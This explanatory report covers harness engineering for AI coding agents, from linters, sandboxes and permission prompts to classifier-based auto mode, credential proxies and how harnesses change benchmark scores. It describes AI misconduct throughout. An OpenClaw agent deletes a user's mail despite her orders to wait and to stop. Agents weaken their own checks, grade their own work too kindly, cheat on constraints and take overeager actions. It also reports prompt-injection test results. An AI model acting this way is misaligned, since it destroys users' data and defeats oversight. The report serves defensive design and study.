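The model can ignore the advice in the message, but the error still keeps out a line with `console.log` if the team runs the linter before every merge and blocks changes that fail. If the agent decides when to run the linter, it may skip the check.

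Böckeler calls such messages "a positive kind of prompt injection". The comparison is apt because the advice reaches the model by the same route as an attack hidden in a tool's output. When Wallace and colleagues first trained a model to rank its instructions, they taught it to ignore every instruction in a tool's output. A model that learned this perfectly would see that the linter had reported an error but ignore the suggested fix. A harness that relies on helpful error messages therefore needs a model that follows instructions from its tools and some way to keep attackers from writing those instructions.

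At OpenAI, Codex also wrote the linters. An agent that can edit a rule can make its code pass by weakening the rule, and Lopopolo describes no separate approval for such edits. A team copying this method could require a person to approve any change to the checks. That would mean far less reading than 2,300 lines a day.

### Guides and sensors

In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler (2026) called the line in the context file a guide and the linter a sensor. A guide acts before the agent does and makes a good first attempt more likely. A sensor observes what the agent has done and helps it correct itself. Control engineers call these feedforward and feedback, and Guo and colleagues complained that context engineering had only feedforward.

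Böckeler argues that a team needs both guides and sensors. Without guides, the agent keeps making the same mistakes and then repairing them, and the team needs sensors to find out whether its rules worked.

She also distinguishes what she calls computational controls, which ordinary programs carry out, from inferential ones, which depend on a model's judgement.

| | Computational | Inferential |
|---|---|---|
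| Guide | A tool that applies ready-made recipes for rewriting code | AGENTS.md; written instructions for a task |
| Sensor | Linters, type checkers, tests for forbidden links between modules | A second agent that reviews the change |

Computational sensors finish in milliseconds or seconds and give reliable results, so a team can run them on every change. Many are older tools that agents now use. SE Radio's July interview *Birgitta Boeckeler on Harness Engineering for AI Agents* (2026) includes among its examples of sensors SonarQube and Semgrep, which programmers were using to analyse code before anyone spoke of harness engineering. Inferential sensors are slower, cost more and may give a different result on a second run, but they can assess qualities that linters can't, such as whether a solution is needlessly complicated.

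An inferential sensor may need a lot of work before it is useful. In March 2026 an Anthropic engineer described building one for long coding jobs. Agents tended to praise their own work when grading it, so the engineer gave the grading to a separate evaluator, which clicked through the running application as a user would. The evaluator and the coding agent agreed in advance on what to test. In one project, a program for making video games, the level editor alone had 27 criteria. If the work fell below the threshold on any grade, the coding agent had to try again.

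In early runs the evaluator found real faults and then approved the work anyway. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt. After several rounds of this the grading was reasonable, but the evaluator still missed bugs in the less obvious parts of the application.

Böckeler compared her list of controls with the failures she had catalogued in coding agents. Computational sensors reliably catch duplicated code, missing tests and style violations. Reviewing agents catch some redundant tests and overcomplicated solutions. Neither kind reliably detects when an agent has misdiagnosed a problem, misunderstood its instructions or added unwanted features. No sensor can establish whether the program is correct if the person never said clearly what it should do.

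She calls checking a program's behaviour "the elephant in the room". Most of the people she sees giving agents a lot of freedom write a specification, check that the tests pass, and then try the program by hand. She thinks this puts too much faith in the tests, which an agent usually wrote too. The faulty tests in *Reflexion* had already shown the danger of relying on tests written by an agent.

Some codebases are also much harder to equip with sensors than others. If a language requires programmers to declare what kind of data each variable holds, a type checker takes almost no extra work to add. Clear boundaries between modules let a team write rules about which modules may depend on which. An old system may have neither, and Böckeler observes that "the harness is most needed where it is hardest to build". OpenAI's team had an easy case because it started with an empty repository and designed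 it around the agent.

She also raises the question of how to interpret a sensor that never reports anything. The code may be good, or the sensor may be checking for the wrong thing. Programmers can estimate how much of their code a set of tests covers, but they have no comparable measure for a harness.

Böckeler treats all this as an attempt to write down what experienced programmers bring to their work unconsciously. They know which conventions matter and which are mere habit, they dislike a 300-line function on sight, and they know they are accountable for their changes, which an agent is not. A team can turn some of that experience into guides and sensors, but someone has to choose which parts. Böckeler recommends improving these controls whenever a problem recurs. She aims to make a repeated mistake less likely, or impossible where that can be done, which is more modest than Hashimoto's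 aim that the agent never make it again.

### Four meanings of one word

By the spring of 2026, "harness" had several meanings, so people who offered to "improve the harness" could mean quite different kinds of work.

| Author | What the term covers |
|---|---|
| Hashimoto | Harness engineering is the habit of making each mistake unrepeatable |
| Trivedy | Everything in an agent that is not the model, including the system prompt |
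| Böckeler | For users of a coding agent, the guides and sensors that they add around it |
| Anthropic, in its work on hosted agents | The loop that calls Claude and passes on its tool calls |

The last and narrowest comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes a service that runs agents for customers. Anthropic separated the harness from the session, a permanent log of events, and from the sandbox in which Claude's code runs. When all three shared one container, a crash could destroy the session. With the log kept elsewhere, a new harness can continue from the last recorded event.

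In June de Macedo tried to settle the matter with a definition that works as a test. A system is an agent harness if and only if it meets four conditions while a task is under way:

- It runs a loop in which what the model observes can change the next step.
- It gives the model tools that can alter something outside it, such as files. Reading alone is not enough.
- It selects what enters and leaves the context according to the content of the task. Cutting off old text when the window is full does not count.
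- It has at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates.

Trivedy's definition is broader than de Macedo's test. It includes the simple loop that resends a conversation to a chatbot, which fails the test because it has no tools. Böckeler's guides and sensors have no loop, so they meet the test only when combined with the coding agent they surround. She shows this by drawing the model, the builder's harness and the user's harness as three nested circles.

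Hashimoto's term names an activity, so the test applies to what that activity produces. His lines in AGENTS.md don't meet any condition about control, because the model can ignore them. A script that runs selected tests doesn't meet one either if the agent can choose not to use it, but it does once the harness runs the script automatically and rejects work that fails the tests.

Anthropic's narrow sense of "harness" is the most likely to mislead anyone asking about safety. It covers the loop that manages the context and routes tool calls, but not the sandbox or the store that keeps customers' credentials away from Claude's code. An audit of the harness in this sense could leave out the strongest protections in the system. In Trivedy's sense, an audit would have to cover the sandbox and the wording of the system prompt.

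De Macedo's test is also hard to apply to borderline cases. Mini-SWE-Agent keeps its whole history in the prompt rather than selecting from it, so strictly it fails the condition on context. Barbaste and colleagues, who adopt the core of de Macedo's definition, still count it as a harness. De Macedo gives the example of a minimal loop that reruns a project's tests and accepts the work only if they pass, and says it meets all four conditions, but nothing in the example selects context either.

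The condition on control is also hard to apply consistently. A log does not meet it because logging does not change what happens during the task. Aider, an open-source coding agent, meets it because it saves each change in a version-control system, where a person can inspect and undo it. This is more useful than a log, but it also leaves the agent free to continue.

All six established coding agents that de Macedo examined pass, but de Macedo concedes that this was nearly certain because they were chosen for being harnesses. The exclusions are more informative. An editor's autocomplete fails because it has no loop and changes nothing by itself. A program that always retrieves, generates and formats in the same order also fails. By that reasoning, Agentless, which repairs software in a fixed sequence, has no harness, although it does a similar job to agents that have one.

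### Inside eleven harnesses

A definition doesn't specify how much each part has to do, but the source code that Barbaste and colleagues read gives an idea of how much this varies. They chose their eleven systems to differ in design, maturity and market position. Four came from model developers: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe, from the French company Mistral. The other seven were open-source projects. They examined the same seven subsystems in a fixed version of each system.

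Four of the seven subsystems correspond to de Macedo's conditions. The other three (the connection to the model, coordination among agents and the means of extension) are additions, and a harness can reduce them to almost nothing. The table gives a very small and a very elaborate version of each subsystem.

| Subsystem | A small version | An elaborate version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Mini-SWE-Agent repeats a single cycle with one tool | OpenHands records every event, so that a session can branch or be replayed |
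| Connection to the model | Mini-SWE-Agent makes one kind of call from one prompt template | Gemini CLI chooses between models while it runs |
| Tools | Mini-SWE-Agent has only a command line | Claude Code has 43 tools and loads some descriptions only when needed |
| Memory and context | Mini-SWE-Agent keeps the entire history | Codex has agents that maintain a memory across sessions |
| Safety and permissions | Mini-SWE-Agent limits cost and steps | Codex combines written policies, a model that reviews approvals and a sandbox |
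| Coordination | Aider has a single agent | Claude Code's agents can start further agents |
| Extension | Mini-SWE-Agent lets programmers substitute their own Python components | Codex installs plugins from a marketplace |

Even the loop involves decisions that a user never sees. A model may request several tool calls at once, and running them together saves time but can cause trouble if two of them change the same file. Claude Code runs a tool alongside others only if its programmers have marked it as safe, so searches and file reads can overlap but edits run alone. OpenHands is more precise, because each tool declares which files, terminal or browser it will use, and only calls that need the same one have to wait. OpenHands also checks for five signs that an agent is stuck, such as repeating an action that keeps producing the same error.

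The systems range from 100 lines of code in Mini-SWE-Agent to around 1.1 million in Codex. Most of the extra code handles safety, error recovery, users' needs and ways to add features, rather than helping an agent complete a task. In OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, about three-fifths of the non-test code is for the terminal, web and desktop interfaces. Mini-SWE-Agent's reported test scores are in the same range as those of much larger systems, though each system's makers ran the tests themselves and used different models.

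None of the eleven harnesses used vector search to retrieve code, and none was built on a general framework for agents, though many developers would have expected both. To find code, they searched for words and file names or used the structure of the code. Barbaste and colleagues note the irony that none uses the framework made by LangChain, whose employee did much to define the harness. LangChain has since released its own harness, Deep Agents.

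The study describes how harnesses are built but does not test which designs work better, so a feature that most of them share may be useful or merely fashionable. Its account of Claude Code is based on source code that became public in March 2026, four months older than the newest versions of the others, and the product may have changed since. The study includes OpenClaw, one of the eleven, for contrast, because it is a personal assistant that passes programming work to other agents.

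The harnesses differ most in safety. On three operating systems, Codex and Gemini CLI can confine an agent using the system's own features. OpenHands can run the agent in a separate container, and Claude Code has a sandbox that the user has to turn on. OpenCode has no sandbox, but it has rules about which commands need approval. Aider has no sandbox either, and Pi, a deliberately minimal harness, omits one by design. De Macedo's study of six systems likewise found more variety in control than in any other part. Pi is a complete harness by most of the definitions above, but its users still have to set their own limits on what the agent can reach.

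## 2025 and 2026: safety rules move from instructions to permissions and sandboxes

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent to look through one of her inboxes and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent, which ran on the open-source assistant OpenClaw, began moving her mail to the trash in bulk.

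Willison (2026) quoted Yue's account and described the screenshot she posted. Over three minutes she asked the agent what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to her Mac mini and killed the programs there. By then the agent had removed hundreds of messages.

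Yue concluded that her instruction had been lost during compaction. The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, but her real inbox was so large that the harness had to compact the session. This was her own diagnosis, and she had some doubts about it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and she wondered whether she had missed one. The agent later admitted breaking her rule, but this doesn't show that the rule had survived compaction, because Yue may have put it back in the context window by complaining.

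### Whether compaction could have caused it

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* on Yue's case. They gave an agent an inbox to review and told it not to act until the user said so. When the session passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted user then wrote something like "continue", which did not authorize any deletion. The agent never deleted mail before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions.

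The summary had dropped the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in 28 of those. The agent deleted mail in only 2 of the other 25 sessions, where the summary kept the rule. These results make Yue's diagnosis plausible, though they can't show what the summary in her own session contained.

The model in that experiment, gpt-oss-120b, was much weaker than the best available in 2026. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on long programming tasks. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a program without copying the original, going online, or basing its version on the original's code. The summary prompt explicitly asked the model to keep such constraints, but on average the first summary was missing about one of the three rules and the tenth was missing about two. The losses accumulated because each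 summary was based on the one before and nothing restored a lost rule.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per compaction, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 of the three.

Prohibitions seem especially easy to lose. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 requirements. The summaries lost 6% of the requests for features but 37% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. The researchers attribute this to the model summarizing what it needs to continue the task, whereas a prohibition matters only for continuing it correctly. An agent can also work out from its files what it is building, but an instruction like "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation.

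A builder who watches only whether tasks succeed could easily miss this, because more frequent compaction made no measurable difference to the scores of two of the models. In the experiment with three rules, however, agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, so the loss of a rule can't explain every violation.

Wang and colleagues propose having a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of standing rules, which the harness adds to each summary. The list retained more than 90% of the rules in all three test settings, and models then chose the permitted option 93% to 96% of the time in multiple-choice questions. But the rules are still text, which a model can fail to follow. When the researchers restated the rule to the inbox agent after compaction, it still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions.

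### Where Yue's rule would have survived

Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that Yue had given the rule only in the chat. The rule would have survived compaction in the agent's memory file, where the agent wrote it after the incident. AGENTS.md could also have preserved it, since OpenClaw can put chosen sections of that file back into the context after compaction. OpenClaw's *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable* includes "Red Lines" as one of these sections in its example settings. Training the rule into the model would have preserved it too, but in all three cases the model could still have failed to follow it.

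A check in code would have been stronger than an instruction. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes how code on the user's computer compares each command with a list and then runs it, refuses it or asks the user. The settings are in a file that compaction does not change. Yue's agent reached Gmail through a command-line tool called `gog`. She could have let `gog` run searches without approval and required approval for everything else. Allowing the whole tool would have let it delete emails without approval too.

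OpenClaw had documented these approvals by 20 January, a month before the incident, but users have to choose the stricter settings. In the later version of the documentation, the default is to run commands on the user's computer without asking, which OpenClaw calls "YOLO mode".

The surest protection was an account that could not change the mail. In January, gogcli (2026), the documentation for `gog`, listed full access to Gmail as the default. It also described a read-only login that makes Google refuse any changes, but its examples were for Drive and Calendar, not Gmail. By September, the documentation opened with an example of a read-only Gmail search and offered narrower Gmail permissions.

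A permission that forbids only permanent deletion would not have stopped Yue's agent from moving messages to the trash, but it would have given her some time to recover them.

According to Tom's Hardware, some readers told Yue that OpenClaw's built-in stop command is the single word "stop". If they were right, all her messages may have failed because they contained other words. Requiring the exact word would make the command less useful to someone who is panicking.

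### Asking a person before each action

Claude Code initially relied on a check like the one Yue needed. It could read files freely, but it needed the user's approval before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers, who could judge what a command would do.

Within weeks, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to them. Its usage records showed that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

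Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude submitted for approval but only 3% of individual actions, so they were evidently willing to refuse when a question seemed worth reading. The high approval rate for actions doesn't by itself prove that people were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips approval prompts.

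To test attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task. During the task, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a practice environment, so they risked less than someone handling their own files. They also knew they were in a study, though not what it was measuring, so the exact rate may not apply to ordinary users. These conditions don't as easily explain the decline over a session, which also fits what Anthropic had seen in practice.

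Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt Claude more often while it is working. They seem to watch the general direction of the work instead of checking each step. This approach depends on noticing a problem in time and being able to stop the agent, and Yue could not stop hers from her phone.

### A boundary enforced by the operating system

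Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) introduced a way for Claude Code to ask for permission less often. Claude Code can run its commands in a sandbox built on existing features of macOS and Linux. The user decides which folders and internet addresses the sandbox allows, and Claude needs approval only to go beyond them.

When Claude runs a project's tests in a sandbox, the operating system lets them write to the project's folder but not elsewhere on the computer. Any internet connection has to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the address. The same restrictions apply to any program the tests start, so Claude Code doesn't have to recognize every dangerous command in advance.

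A sandbox needs to restrict both network access and file access. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any private file it was able to read, and one that could change files anywhere might alter the programs that restrict its network access.

In internal use, Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. With fewer prompts, developers might give each one more attention. But the figure doesn't measure safety. Anthropic did not report how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or whether people judged the remaining prompts any better.

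The sandbox covers the commands that Claude runs, but Claude Code's built-in file tools, its hooks and the separate programs that supply extra tools still run directly on the user's computer, according to Anthropic's documentation. To restrict those as well, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside an isolated environment.

Limiting which files and network addresses the agent could reach would not have protected Yue's inbox either. The agent needed access to Gmail to read the messages, and it could delete them over the same connection. Anthropic now advises builders to treat each permitted address as permission for everything that can be done through it. To allow reading but block deleting, a builder has to restrict what the agent can do with the account or check what each request would do.

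### A model that reviews another model's actions

In March 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Code an auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of the approval decisions that the user would otherwise make. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asks Claude to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program. Claude finds branches on the team's shared server and tries to delete them, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

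1. Claude Code first applies fixed rules. Reading files and editing them within the project need no review, but deleting shared branches does.
2. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Code removes Claude's own explanations, so that it cannot talk the classifier into approving, and the output of tools, which might contain a prompt injection.
3. The classifier gives a quick yes or no. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step.
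4. If it still objects, the harness blocks the deletion and tells Claude why. Claude then has to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops Claude and asks the user.

Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions. The table shows its error rates for the quick check alone and for the full review.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 actions) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000 attempts) |
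|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The often-quoted figure of 83% comes from the middle column, which covers "overeager" actions, where Claude was trying to help but went further than the user had authorized. The full review caught about 83% of these 52 actions and missed 17%, or about 9. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The examples came from Anthropic employees, who had refused the action or had it flagged afterwards, so the test leaves out any action that nobody noticed.

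The second look greatly reduced needless blocks but let through some dangerous actions that the quick check had flagged. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, it might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

Later tests were more favorable. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because a model did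 the grading.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Hightower (2026) wrote that the "safety load moved" and thought most teams had not adapted their harnesses. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It says auto mode suits people who would otherwise skip the permission prompts, but concedes it may be a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

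A reviewer like this might have stopped Yue's agent by comparing its commands with her instruction, but only if the harness still gave the reviewer her original message after compaction.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Anthropic describes the change as a shift in focus from what an agent does to what it is able to do. As with the email assistant's deletion rule, a sandbox or a restricted account makes some actions impossible rather than less likely. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reported in July that the company now considers such fixed limits essential to agent safety.

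Anthropic argues that better models still need limits, because people also give them more access. In an invented example, training reduces the chance of a disastrous action from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but the agent gains access to systems where a mistake would do 100 times as much damage. The expected damage is then ten times higher. Anthropic calls the amount of damage an agent could do its "blast radius", and tries to limit it first.

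Auto mode fits only partly into this change, because its verdicts still come from a model. Anthropic therefore presents it as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one. Claude Code now uses auto mode by default, but users had to turn on the sandbox themselves in the version that Barbaste and colleagues studied. As a result, many users still depend mainly on a model's judgment, though that model is no longer the one doing the work.

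### Keeping credentials away from the agent's code

An agent often needs a credential, such as a password or access token, to use someone's calendar or code repository. Anthropic's early design for Managed Agents, its hosted service, kept credentials in the same container where Claude's code ran. An attacker needed only to get Claude to read them, and could then use the stolen tokens to start new sessions without the original restrictions.

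Giving each token fewer rights is the obvious precaution, and OWASP recommends something similar. Anthropic thought this was not enough, because a builder still has to guess what an increasingly capable model might manage to do with a limited token. It therefore moved the credentials out of reach of the sandbox. For a tool that works with an outside service, such as a calendar, the process is as follows:

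1. A secure store outside the sandbox, called a vault, holds the customer's access token for the calendar.
2. Claude requests a calendar action. The request goes to a proxy, along with a different token that identifies the session.
3. The proxy uses the session token to find the right credential in the vault, and makes the request to the calendar service itself.
4. The result goes back to Claude. The harness and the sandbox never receive the calendar credential.

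For code repositories, the service instead uses the access token while setting up the sandbox. It configures the connection so that Claude can later fetch and send changes without handling the token.

This protects the credential from theft, but it doesn't by itself prevent misuse. If Claude is allowed to delete calendar entries, the proxy will forward mistaken deletions too. The proxy in Claude Code's web version does more. For example, it attaches the real credential only after checking that Claude is sending its changes only to the branch chosen for the task. A mail proxy could similarly forward searches but hold every deletion until the user approves it.

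In Managed Agents, Yue's instruction would also have survived in the separate session log. But the harness or the model would have had to retrieve it, and possibly nothing would have triggered that retrieval.

### The costs of limits

Every limit on an agent removes some of the things people use it for. According to Krebs on Security (2026), OpenClaw is "most useful when it has complete access to your digital life". A read-only assistant would have kept Yue's mail safe, but it could not have archived newsletters. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on the company's servers. It can do little harm there, but it also can't work with the files on the user's computer or keep a workspace from one session to the next.

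Limits also take effort to maintain. A developer has to adjust the sandbox whenever an agent needs a new capability, and some tasks need access that defeats the isolation. Anthropic had to change the sandbox for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work. Because many of its users can't judge a technical command, the company at first ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help with the problem.

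A more precise limit sometimes leaves the model able to do more. Cowork has a folder setting that lets Claude read and change files but not delete them. Yue wanted a similar limit for her mail.

Agents and attackers have got past some of Anthropic's boundaries. The company reports that the weak points were usually components it had built itself, while the widely used isolation software underneath held up. It advises other builders to use established components where they can. This reduces the risk, but a product with unusual needs will usually still require some custom code to connect those components.

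Isolation can also hide an agent from a company's security team. These teams often install software on employees' computers to detect suspicious activity, and when businesses evaluated Cowork, some asked why this software could not monitor Claude. The virtual machine that contained Claude also kept the monitoring software out. Anthropic lets administrators export records of Claude's activity, but admits that this is not the same as watching it live. A company therefore has to choose between an agent that can reach less and one that its security team can observe more closely.

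### Relying on judgment where no limit fits

Some decisions are too specific for a permission to settle. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked Claude to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. Claude searched for it, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An access rule could stop Claude from deleting other people's jobs. But if the user had two jobs with similar names, the rule wouldn't identify the right one, and Claude would have to notice the ambiguity and ask.

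Anthropic accepts that where no suitable boundary exists, training and other measures aimed at the model have to provide more of the protection. A test it commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs gives some evidence that they can. The firm tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. An average of 0.09% of the attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models running with no permission prompts and no reviewer. Auto mode reduced this to zero, so the models' own resistance accounted for nearly all of the protection. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded when the model had full access and 5.83% when it ran with Codex's automatic review, which suggests that an outside check matters more when the model is less resistant.

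Judgment also affects how an agent responds to a limit. When one approach is blocked, a capable model may look for another way to finish the job, including one nobody thought to forbid. When auto mode blocks an action, the harness therefore sends Claude a message to respect the purpose of the restriction and not try to get around it. That message is another written instruction, and its effect depends on training.

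Even with a read-only account, Yue would have depended on the model to judge which messages were worth keeping. If she had then approved a list of several hundred deletions without reading it closely, the mail server would have carried out the bad suggestions along with the good ones.

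## 2026: what harnesses add and what models take back

Some parts of a harness only limit what an agent can do, such as a read-only account that protects a mailbox. Harness builders also claimed that their code made agents better at their tasks. In 2026 several teams tested this claim by keeping the model fixed and changing only the code and text around it.

### LangChain's climb on Terminal-Bench

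Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, in fields from debugging to biology. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes how LangChain's coding agent rose from just outside the top 30 on this test to the top 5. Its score went from 52.8% to 66.5%, or about 12 more tasks, with the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex, throughout.

The team had agents read the records of failed runs and suggest changes. In the most common failure, the agent wrote a solution, reread its code, decided it looked right and stopped. The team added advice on planning, testing and fixing to the system prompt, and wrote a hook that reminds the agent to check its work against the task just before it finishes. Other code listed the available folders and programs at the start, warned the agent when time was short, and suggested a new approach after it had edited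 the same file many times.

Part of the gain came from working within the time limit. At the highest reasoning setting, the agent ran out of time so often that it scored 53.9%, compared with 63.6% one setting lower. The final version used the most reasoning for planning and checking, and less in between. Trivedy points out that real programming seldom has such strict time limits. LangChain measured the improvement on the same tasks whose failures it had studied, so some of the gain may not carry over to other work.

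Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored far lower on Terminal-Bench in Claude Code than in a custom harness. Changing the harness does not always matter this much. *Evaluating Deep Agents CLI on Terminal Bench 2.0* (Trivedy and Yurtsev, 2025) reports that the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 42.5% in LangChain's harness, roughly the same as in Claude Code.

### Testing one part at a time

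LangChain changed several things together. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, tried to find out which parts of a harness help. They started with GPT-5.4 and a harness whose only tool was a command line, then let agents improve the harness in rounds:

1. The coding agent attempts every Terminal-Bench task at least twice.
2. A second agent reads the records and reports why each task succeeded or failed.
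3. A third agent edits the harness. With each edit it writes down which tasks it expects to fix and which it might break.
4. The next round tests those predictions, and the program undoes edits that did not work.

Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score from 69.7% to 77.0%. The researchers then separately added each part of the finished harness to the original one. "Middleware" here means code that runs around model calls and tool calls, as hooks do.

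| Harness | All 89 tasks (%) | The 30 hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| With the new memory | 75.3 | 63.3 |
| With the new tools | 73.0 | 46.7 |
| With the new middleware | 71.9 | 50.0 |
| With the new system prompt | 67.4 | 46.7 |
| With all four | 77.0 | 53.3 |
| OpenAI's Codex | 71.9 | 56.7 |

The system prompt, 79 lines of general advice on how to work, was the only part that lowered the overall score. Lin and colleagues explain that much of its advice depended on the other three parts, but the loss was only about two tasks, so it could also be chance. The memory was also written guidance, but its 12 lessons covered particular situations, such as leaving a margin when a task sets a performance target. The result therefore counts more against general advice than against written guidance as a whole.

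Memory, tools and middleware added a total of 11.1 points when tested separately, but the complete harness added only 7.3. On the hard tasks, memory alone did better than the complete harness. Several parts pushed the agent to verify its work before finishing, and with all of them active, the agent used its limited turns to repeat the same checks.

The complete harness carried over better to new models than to a new kind of test. It raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, it raised the score only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two problems, though it used 12% fewer tokens.

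The third agent correctly predicted about half of the tasks that its harness edits fixed, but only 11% of the tasks they broke. So a builder who changes a harness to improve one thing has to rerun the other tests too, including those for safety.

### How little can be enough

Reported scores for the 100-line Mini-SWE-Agent are close to those of far larger harnesses, but Barbaste and colleagues caution that the models differed. Lin and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because they started with a similarly simple harness and compared it with larger ones on the same tasks. It scored 69.7%, two tasks behind Codex and well ahead of the open-source OpenCode, which scored 47.2%.

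A large harness can make a weak model perform worse. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on spreadsheets, simulated phone and web apps, and chemistry. The model averaged 23.3% with a single command-line tool, 20.5% in LangChain's Deep Agents and 15.9% in Claude Code. The researchers think a model of this size handles long lists of general tools poorly. It averaged 41.7% in harnesses designed for each field. How much a harness helps depends on whether it supplies something the model lacks for the task.

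### One model, 70% or 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals players must work out. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November 2026, the first perfect score. That run used an adapted harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model scored 70.3% with the standard one.

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and compacts long sessions.

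In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

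OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised. Its changes therefore restored conditions the model had learned to work in, whereas LangChain's checklist taught a method. The people who set the human baseline also remembered their thoughts between moves.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without company-specific settings makes the comparison fair. By September, ARC Prize had decided to publish both scores because they measure different things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness tests how models compare under identical conditions, while the adapter tests how well each model does with the features its maker designed for it.

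| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |

The choice of harness changes which model ranks first. Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads in ARC Prize's main list, where Fable's 97.7% presumably also comes from an adapter. The harness also mattered more than the reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapter at every reasoning setting, including none, while its standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

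The tester's choice of harness, like the choice of prompt, can cause a test for dangerous abilities to understate what a model can do. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Floridi (2026) notes that harness settings can change a model's reported score several-fold. Since the name of a model or product does not identify what was tested, Floridi proposes a standard record of which model ran in which version of which harness, with any changes made during the run.

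### Parts that stopped being useful

Some harness code makes up for a weakness that the next model doesn't have. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work early as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window, which the company calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, since the same session carried on with a shorter history. Anthropic's engineers therefore added resets, which cleared the window and started a new agent with a written handover. The resets worked, but they made the harness slower and more complicated and increased its token use.

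With Claude Opus 4.5 the habit had largely gone. The resets, Anthropic writes, "had become dead weight".

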